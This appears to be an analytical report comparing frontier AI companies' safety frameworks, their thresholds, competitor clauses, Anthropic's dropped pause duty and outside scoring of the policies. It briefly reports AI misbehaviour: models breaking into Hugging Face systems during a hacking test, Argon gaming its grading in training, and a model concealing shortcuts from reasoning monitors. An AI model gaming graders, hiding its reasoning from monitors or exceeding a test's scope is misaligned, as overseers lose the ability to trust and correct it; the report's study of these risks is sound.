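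Google's main fixed duty is to assess a new frontier model against its CCLs and TCLs before the first external deployment. It defines frontier models partly as those whose general abilities are near or above those of other Google models. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a CCL.

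If the assessment finds that a model has reached none of the levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable for both development and release. A test that underestimates the model therefore removes every later requirement. If the model has reached a level, the requirements depend on what Google wants to do with it.

| Requirement | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Further development |
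|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Yes | No | No |
| The same for risks from AI research and misalignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| A safety case | At any CCL | At the AI research CCLs | No |
| Adequate security for the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a half-trained model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen, OpenAI would have to stop developing it. Google could finish training the model and give its own staff access, provided it judged the weights secure enough. Before selling access to the public, Google would have to build and test safeguards, write a safety case and obtain internal approval. The same rule would apply to a far more dangerous model, because Google has only one critical capability level (CCL) for each kind of misuse.

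The reasoning is that a model inside the company cannot help an outside attacker unless someone steals it. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. This argument is fair for weapons advice but weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, so Google extends some requirements to internal use.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced this extension for "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced AI research abilities. Version 3.1 refers instead to high-risk deployments, such as building security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better criterion because three engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security software could do more damage than thousands of employees who use it to summarize memos.

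Google's framework still leaves a gap for testing and training. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking ability. A test run like that does not clearly fit Google's definition of internal deployment, which is a release to employees for internal use. If it counts as further development, the framework requires security for the weights but no monitoring of what the model does. Google may well monitor such runs anyway, since its report on Argon has a section on monitoring and prevention.

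### Recommended security and proportionate safeguards

Security is the only requirement that also applies during development, and Google appears at first to have fixed it precisely. Google's security levels follow the goals of RAND's five-level scale, but not RAND's specific measures. For all three kinds of misuse, Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's second level. It may include teams that look for insider threats, mock attacks by skilled testers, and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour. Google recommends level 3 when AI substantially accelerates AI research and level 4 when AI can fully automate a research team.

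Google set the security level for weapons by considering who might steal the model. The attackers who would gain most from the model's advice have modest resources, so they are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. For hacking, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but argues that automated defenses could limit the harm and that tighter security would slow innovation too much. This assumes defenders could repair their systems about as fast as a state with a stolen model could attack them, which may be true of a large bank but is doubtful for a small hospital.

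These security levels are recommendations for the whole field, and they work as defaults rather than fixed minimums. Google may proceed with less if it decides that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches what rivals apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The stated levels still give critics a standard to hold the company to.

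Google leaves the choice of safeguards against misuse even more open. It says it cannot always predict what future models will need, so it may choose specific measures only when a model reaches a level. OpenAI gave a similar reason for leaving its Critical standard blank. Google does prescribe the process: developers build safeguards, attack them to find weaknesses, estimate the remaining risk, and submit the result for approval. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, which Google defines as an "assessable argument" that the severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level.

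Google judges whether a safeguard is sufficient by proportionality, weighing the safeguard's effects against the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Judges also balance competing interests when states limit rights. Robert Alexy's version of that test includes a scale on which greater harm requires a weightier reason, but Google provides no scale. Its framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The GovAI analysis points out that readers cannot tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, but the company's framework makes clear that the chief executive decides.

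### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first withheld it from the public to prevent misuse by hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It gave selected cybersecurity defenders access through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that these users received the model without its usual guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

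The framework allows this arrangement because Google may consider the size of a release when it judges the remaining risk. With refusals switched off, much of the protection had to come from vetting users. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Refusals and monitoring then had to provide the protection that vetting no longer could.

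Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both TCLs and the CCLs in all the framework's areas. It also covers how well the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons resist jailbreaks. Google had outsiders test the model for all three kinds of misuse, which was more than it had promised. The framework leaves outside involvement to the company's discretion, so Google could skip it next time without breaking a rule.

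Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026) reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The framework allows Google to use its own progress as evidence because no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. This is reasonable and probably works better than a benchmark, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own work.

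That account soon became harder to interpret because of an interview published on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu, who had announced Argon's general release, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a growing share of the work while ideas become harder to find, which would keep overall progress on trend. The lab could also have sped up since October. Without a figure for "substantially", nobody outside Google can tell how close it is to the acceleration level.

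Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This behavior matters because, under the framework, Google may accept a model at the stealth level without further safeguards if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Relying on behavioral tests to judge this is risky because a model reaches the stealth level partly by being good at working out its circumstances, so it might recognize that it is being tested.

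Google's main example of a further safeguard is monitoring a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa described how easily training can damage this safeguard. In one training run, Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning as well. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

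Google cited the accident to illustrate why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. The framework does not prohibit such penalties, and it exempts further development from its requirements for deployment safeguards. So Google could weaken a safeguard during training, when it isn't yet required, and discover the loss only when it needs the safeguard for deployment. A ban on these penalties could apply to every training run, whatever the model's abilities.

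### What twelve policies have in common

Google's mixture of fixed tests and flexible safeguards is fairly typical of the twelve policies in METR's latest comparison, from December 2025. The only elements that all twelve share are deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Safeguards and accountability can mean almost anything, and the update procedure lets developers change the rest. Katharine Young objects that looking for a minimum core in what states already agree on tends to produce a thin one, and her objection applies here too.

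The companies differ more on when to stop. METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, Naver and Elon Musk's xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. METR counted any policy with such a condition, however weak, and used older versions of Anthropic's and Google's policies. Two months later, Anthropic ended its general duty to stop, so METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development is now too high.

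If-then rules depend on testing, but commitments to test are not universal either. Nine policies state when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and only seven commit it to drawing out a model's full abilities. xAI makes neither commitment. Its numerical thresholds are easy to check once a model has been tested, but xAI could meet them by running an easy test or by testing late. It also describes its metrics and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

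Companies can use the same words to mean different things. Microsoft's critical level includes a model that greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, while OpenAI would rate the same model only High. The policies also cover different dangers. Meta's thresholds concern cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, with nothing on automated AI research, while Cohere's policy is largely about harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. A regulator who wrote a common minimum from these documents would first have to choose which dangers it should cover.

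### Meta's thresholds and Shanghai's red lines

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them, such as small groups with low or moderate skills consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures in biology. As METR quotes the policy, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. This rule is firmer than Google's because it covers development and concerns the danger itself as well as the security of the weights.

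The weak point of Meta's duty to stop is its threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. If another tool already offers the same help, Meta's model arguably enables nothing unique, and the duty never applies. The threshold can therefore rise as dangerous tools become more common, without any decision by Meta.

A Chinese framework separates fixed duties from growing ones more sharply than most of METR's twelve companies do, none of which is from mainland China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as guidance for developers. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines mark risks that no developer should tolerate. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring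 it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over deployment. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

The Shanghai framework's yellow line is similar to Google's alert threshold, except that crossing it calls for stronger protection, whereas Google may respond by moving the alert. The red line differs more from a CCL. Google treats a CCL as the point at which it must start making a case for release, while under the Shanghai framework a developer should stop at a red line. The framework's duties increase up to the red line and are fixed beyond it.

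When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found none beyond a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and it could not rule out that most were also there for biological and chemical risks. The tests therefore show how the yellow zone works in practice, but not whether a developer would suspend work on a valuable model. The developer would also decide whether suspending "development, deployment or both" means more than delaying a release.

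### Three companies compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly treat procedures as fixed and leave the amount of acceptable risk to their own judgment. None of them ties a duty to its revenue or staff size, although Google DeepMind belongs to one of the richest companies in the world.

| Company | Fixed | Grows with model capability | Left to the company's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
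| Anthropic | Regular Risk Reports; channels for staff to report violations; current ASL-3 protections as a minimum | Protections for more kinds of use; outside review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Whether a model has crossed a threshold; whether to pause in most situations |
| OpenAI | Automated tests before each frontier release; yearly review of the framework | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical | The missing Critical standards; how much risk may remain; when to use outside testers |
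| Google DeepMind | Assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, except for some low-risk releases; yearly review of the framework | A lighter process at TCLs; safety cases at CCLs; higher recommended security for AI research | Which safeguards to use; whether to meet the recommended security level; what risk is proportionate |

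## When may a company lower its own floor?

A company can weaken its own minimum by amending the policy or by relying on a competitor clause, which makes its safety duty depend on what rival developers do. Competitor clauses use the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a terrorist can get the same advice from a rival's unguarded model, a company that refuses to give it may protect nobody.

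### Three competitor clauses

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all accept this reasoning, but on different terms.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can count rivals' models | After confirming that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | When similar public models have few or weaker safeguards | When risk across the industry is high and its own share looks small |
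| Limit on how far it can go | Must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk | Its own view of acceptable risk | Its own view that the benefits justify the risk |
| What it must disclose | That it has made the change, and information to show it is still more protective | Nothing specific | How rivals compare, how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation |
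| Who must approve | Company leadership | An unnamed "governance function" | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause for lowering safeguards is the strictest, requiring the company to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted. When the clause appeared in April 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune also reported that safety experts were split over the changes to the framework.

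The duty to stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. If the rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 percent, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 25 percent and still be ahead. It would only have to judge that overall risk would not "meaningfully" increase. The clause also has no end date, so OpenAI would not have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

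OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not attach the clause's conditions to that step. A rival's poorly safeguarded model could therefore change an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its floor.

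Google DeepMind has only this looser kind of provision. It reasons that if other models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk. It applies this comparison to misuse but omits it from its list of considerations for judging safeguards against misaligned models. That makes sense, because a model that sabotages Google's own systems does the same damage whatever rivals have released. For security, the comparison covers both kinds of risk. Google may accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models, and it believes its recommended levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them. A thief who fails at Google can try another company, but if every company reasons this way, each can wait for the others to strengthen security first.

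Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows rivals' actions to raise the company's duties. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must delay development and release as needed until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their safety and delay until it does. It must also make "a significant effort" to match any single rival's clearly better safeguard that would cost it about the same, but it need not delay to do so.

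Neither duty to delay covers the wide gap between having a clear lead and having uniformly careful rivals. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and three have published convincing evidence of strong safeguards while the fourth publishes nothing. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and it lacks strong evidence about the fourth company, so neither duty applies. Missing information works in Anthropic's favor here, whereas a state that wants to fall below the minimum core has to prove its excuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

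Anthropic sets more procedural requirements for marginal-risk arguments than the other two companies do. But its policy does not specify who decides whether such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the Risk Report on their own if the role were minor.

### How small additions build up

Marginal reasoning has a problem even when every company applies it honestly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 a year before a series of ten releases. Each developer shows that its model adds no more than 10 percent to the existing risk, and regulators and boards accept that this is small.

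After the first release, the risk is 1.1 times the original. The second developer adds 10 percent to the new figure, bringing it to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the original. After five releases the risk is about 1.61 times the original, and after ten it is about 2.6 times. The yearly chance has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 2.6 in 1,000, although no developer added more than 10 percent to the risk at the time of its release. The tenth release alone adds about 24 percent of the original risk, but this is only 10 percent of the risk after the ninth release.

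If there were instead a ceiling on total risk, set at 1.5 times the original level, the first four releases would fit, at 1.46 times, and the fifth would not. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model is no more dangerous than the fourth. But someone has to reject the release that would break the ceiling, and a company that considers only the risk it adds never will.

The risks need not compound like this. If attackers use whichever model is easiest to abuse, a second unguarded model with the same abilities may add almost no risk, and the marginal argument is then correct. But the argument holds only while the models are interchangeable, and a frontier developer's newest model is usually worth releasing because it can do something the others cannot. If two companies each relax their safeguards because of the other, neither alone can reduce the risk much by tightening its own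 again.

OpenAI and Google partly avoid a moving baseline when they define their thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a High model gives a novice in making a weapon with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google compares the harm from misuse with a world without generative AI. Rivals' releases cannot change either baseline. But once a model has crossed the threshold, both companies may consider what other current models can do when they decide how much risk is acceptable, so the level of risk they accept can change as rivals release new models.

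Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. In the example, Anthropic would have to discuss the 2.6 as well as the 10 percent in its report. Readers would at least learn how far the risk had risen, but Anthropic could still go ahead.

### Why Anthropic ended its duty to pause

Anthropic also cited its rivals when it ended its general duty to pause in February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic concluded that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but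 thought it likely enough to prepare for.

When Anthropic announced the new policy, it explained that the old one had depended on governments and rivals acting too. The company had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade them, and it had expected to need their help with the strongest safeguards. But test results were too ambiguous to persuade many people, and politicians turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

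As Williams and Freund explain, the old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because that finding could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a serious flaw in any if-then rule where the company that judges whether the condition is met also bears the consequences. But it is at least as good a reason to let outsiders make the judgment as to remove the consequences.

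Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. They first reacted negatively but came to value the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

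Their list leaves out a time-limited pause. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, three months when safeguards were inadequate, and to let its board decide in public whether to continue after that. The collective-action argument is much weaker against such a promise than against an open-ended one. A company waiting for security that RAND considers currently impossible might wait for years and lose its place. But OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September after its pauses in August 2026, and Anthropic paused general releases in November without waiting for its rivals to agree.

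OpenAI chose the timing of its pause, so its experience does not show that a company could safely promise such pauses in advance. It does make the choice between racing and irrelevance look less stark than it did in February. OpenAI has also called for pacing frontier development through "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention. If leading companies want a joint rule, each one's fear of stopping alone is a reason to get it written soon.

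### What a pause would have told others

Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A costly pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, which might have helped solve the collective-action problem. A long report in which the company finds the risk too high and then justifies the release would probably not have the same effect.

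A defender of Anthropic could reply that a pause convinces people only if they can see the danger for themselves. If the tests were ambiguous, politicians might decide that Anthropic was being alarmist while rivals took its customers and staff. The company would then have lost its influence for nothing. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the timing and the evidence. The same pause might persuade many more people after a visible accident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

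Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from press coverage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Painter feared that without a threshold that could halt development, there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. To people inside a company, the ten releases in the example above would look much like this.

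Critics also object to the rewrite on political grounds. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, has argued that lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz thinks this counts against dropping firm commitments, because a practice that no company has promised is harder to turn into law. Williams and Freund argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, the problem can only be solved collectively, the company should campaign harder for strong regulation than it has. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

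### Was the pause ever binding?

Anthropic's old commitment allowed exceptions, although its 2026 policy describes it as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any frontier developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

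To use the competitor clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund write that the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones, but under Version 3 it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Each amendment therefore made the competitor clause easier to satisfy.

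Few people outside the company seem to have understood the commitment as conditional, and some employees encouraged others to read it as unconditional. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critic had evidently not read it. He quoted its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses facing the Sirens.

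Hubinger has defended his remarks by saying he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. That is a fair reading of one sentence, since a policy can state clear conditions and still permit amendment. But it doesn't answer Habryka's wider complaint that the company gained from the impression that its commitments were firm. According to Mowshowitz, people relied on such statements when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

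Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He thought Habryka had picked a bad example in Hubinger, but he agreed that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. He also said that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely visible to staff in January 2025, more than a year before version 3 appeared. In the meantime, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both kept the duty to pause.

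That delay matters more than whether "commitment" was the right word. Staff could see that Anthropic was considering an end to the pause, while outsiders had only the published policy to plan around. If, as Mowshowitz reports, the board approved the new version only shortly before its release, Anthropic could not have announced a final decision much earlier. But publishing a draft earlier would have been little burden and would have given people a chance to object.

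Most critics did not argue that Anthropic should stop developing AI just because it had once promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change early, and would now describe its plans as things it is "intending" to do. He has also promised that if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company, he will say publicly that he was wrong. The pause that began on 30 November could become such a case if it lasts.

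### How rights law judges a step backward

A government that cuts a social program also raises the question of when circumstances excuse a broken promise. General Comment No. 3 requires a full justification for any retrogressive measure. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gave more detail in a 2007 statement on available resources, written while states were negotiating a procedure for individual complaints.

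Suppose the rich state in the earlier example closes a third of its rural clinics during a recession. Under the 2007 statement, the state has to prove that it considered the decision carefully and made full use of the resources it had. If it blames a lack of money, the Committee looks at the country's level of development, its economic conditions, and other urgent demands on its budget, such as a war or an earthquake. It also considers how serious the harm is, especially whether people have lost part of the minimum core. Finally, it asks whether the government looked for cheaper options and sought help from abroad, or turned down offers without good reason.

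In May 2012, as many governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis, the Committee's chair sent all member states a letter setting further conditions on cuts. Cuts must last only as long as the crisis. They must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm economic and social rights more. They must not discriminate, and the government must use every available means, including taxes, to keep the burden from falling mainly on disadvantaged people. The government must also identify the minimum core and protect it throughout.

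The state could probably defend closing the clinics for two years if it had first raised taxes and borrowed what it could, and if nurses still provided vaccinations and maternity care in every village. It could hardly defend closing them for good to pay for a tax cut. The conditions therefore allow some steps backward, but require the government to show why it took each one and when it will reverse it.

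### Testing the end of the pause

These conditions fit Anthropic only by analogy. One important difference is that Anthropic could always have obeyed its duty to pause by stopping, whereas a bankrupt government cannot build clinics. Anthropic's defense was instead that keeping the duty would do more harm than dropping it, which is close to the test of necessity in the 2012 letter.

On that test, Anthropic gave a serious but incomplete argument. It explained why an open-ended pause could backfire and why it had rejected easier definitions of its future safeguards. It did not show that every milder change would have been worse, such as keeping the old duty with its exception for careless rivals or limiting the length of a pause. The company also acted before the problem had arisen. Similarly, a government that closed clinics because it expected a recession would struggle to convince the Committee.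 In Anthropic's favor, a company that waits until a valuable model is ready will write its new rule under much more pressure, and critics would have found a last-minute change harder to trust.

Anthropic set no date or condition for restoring the general duty, even though it blamed the change on a political climate that might improve. The appendix's duties to delay could restore part of it, but only in two narrow situations. A sunset date would have required the company to justify the change again in light of new evidence, such as the August pauses at OpenAI.

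Governments are supposed to seek help before they make cuts. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is asking the state to bind its rivals too. Version 2 did not require Anthropic to do this in advance, but if Anthropic had used its exception, it would have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to describe its advocacy only when it relies on marginal risk in a high-risk industry. Anthropic plans to promote its recommendations through policy work, but going ahead no longer commits it to a serious push for regulation.

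Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in force as a minimum and added regular reports, but it gave up a guarantee about models it had not yet built. In the clinic example, this is more like repealing a law that entitles every new village to a clinic than closing an existing one. Nobody loses care on the day of the repeal, but the government can now build villages without clinics. Dropping the guarantee was closer to a true retrogressive measure than narrowing the ASL-3 security standard, because the guarantee had been in effect since 2023, whereas Anthropic narrowed the standard before it first applied.

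The analogy is weakest on discrimination, because no group lost a benefit that others kept, but the concern about who carries the burden still applies. Anthropic gains revenue and influence if it continues, while much of the risk falls on people who have no say in its decisions, so it matters who judged the justification. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic gave the public unusually detailed reasons, but it did not need anyone outside the company to accept them before making the change.

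### OpenAI and persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for labeling the origin of digital content. OpenAI would address the rest through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

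OpenAI claimed that the risk of persuasion belonged under its other rules, so most of the Committee's questions about money do not apply. A government might similarly move a service out of its health ministry and argue that nobody had lost anything, but whether that is true depends on what the new office has to do. OpenAI's other rules can stop a campaign from using a model to write propaganda, but they do not keep the old minimum's requirement that the company test, before each release, whether the model has become dangerously persuasive, and hold it back if it has.

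OpenAI removed the persuasion category in the same version that introduced its five criteria for tracked dangers. The removal had some basis, since evidence that a chatbot could cause mass deaths by persuading people was thin. But OpenAI was applying a test it had just written, and it set no date for reconsidering. Google, by contrast, has a critical level for harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, though it labels the level exploratory. It thinks a model that changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations could cause severe harm.

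Part of the missing coverage later reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with the law. The framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which did not qualify for the company's voluntary policy, as well as hacking, weapons and loss of control.

OpenAI explained its removal of persuasion in a few sentences and a change log, far less than Anthropic offered for ending the pause. Removing persuasion was also a smaller loss, because OpenAI had never based its whole policy on it. Neither company had to convince an outsider, and neither made its change temporary.

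### Why companies need to amend

A rule against ever lowering a safeguard would force companies to keep many requirements that were based on guesswork. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and it left the higher safety levels undefined because it couldn't predict what they would need. Some of the details it did specify turned out badly. For example, the requirement to test every three months pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods. A longer interval may well have produced better tests, even though it looks like a weaker rule.

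OpenAI had a similar problem. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. An outdated rule can direct money and attention to the wrong danger. Karnofsky's case against binding commitments, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that companies do not yet know enough to choose them well and may regret the ones they make.

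Amendments can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its outside reviewers, and in July it began requiring public notice of each redaction in a Risk Report. If every promise were permanent, companies would probably promise less. Williams and Freund make a related point when they warn against settling too early on one approach.

This case is strongest for rules about methods. Nobody could have known in 2023 how often to test a model or what share of computing power the tests should use, and better evidence is a good reason to change those numbers. The promise not to build a catastrophically dangerous model without adequate safeguards relied less on technical guesswork, and Anthropic's reason for ending it was not that the company had learned such models were safer than it thought.

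However, Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the company had misjudged what the environment for policy and coordination would look like. That mistake may justify a different promise. But if a company can lower its minimum just because of rivals' behavior and the political mood, the minimum will be weakest when competition is most intense and people need it most.

A company can make its commitments harder to weaken than to strengthen and still remain free to correct mistakes. Anthropic's requirements are the same for either kind of change. It must log the change and publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a weaker rule when it is already in force.

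## Have companies kept their commitments, and can outsiders tell?

Outsiders can usually tell whether a company has published a document it promised, but rarely whether it has secured its models or kept the risk acceptably low, because the company holds most of the evidence. Some researchers have therefore graded the written policies, while others have compared companies' promises with their public conduct. METR, however, has read some of Anthropic's confidential reports.

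### What the written policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI graded the policies of the same twelve companies that METR compared, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a policy could score from 0 percent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent, and firm wording such as "we will" earned more than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

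Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the duty to stop.

These numbers are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that they knew no AI company met. A fairer yardstick is their "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 on audits and 10 on testing, and another scores 20 and 60. They average 45 and 40, but a company that copied the first one's audits and the second one's testing would average 70. Across all 65 criteria, the peer ceiling is 54 percent, three times the median.

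The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median 20. Immature science is a poor excuse for low governance scores, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. G42 scored 90 percent for promising annual outside audits, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

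The policies described who makes decisions more clearly than the criteria for making them. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But most used phrases like "as appropriate" about pausing, and they usually gave executives the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify.

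Stelling and colleagues concluded that the policies currently work better for a company's own learning than for holding it to account. That seems right, but the study assesses only the written policies. A policy gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and a careful company with a short policy scores badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third.

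Companies' rankings depend on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21 percent) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent) because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, considered more than the companies' policies and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### Rewording without explanation

Two companies changed their policies during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify".

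xAI released its model Grok 4 in July, between the two versions. It published no model card (the document that describes a model and its test results), although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded capability thresholds for cyberattacks that had appeared in the draft, and the August version no longer contained them. Nobody outside xAI can show that the company removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the order of events invites the suspicion, and a published explanation might have answered it.

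Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that oversaw decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Version 2.0 also gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of "substantially" faster AI progress. Version 3.0 compares progress only with "historical rates", the unquantified standard that Google later applied to Gemini 4 Argon.

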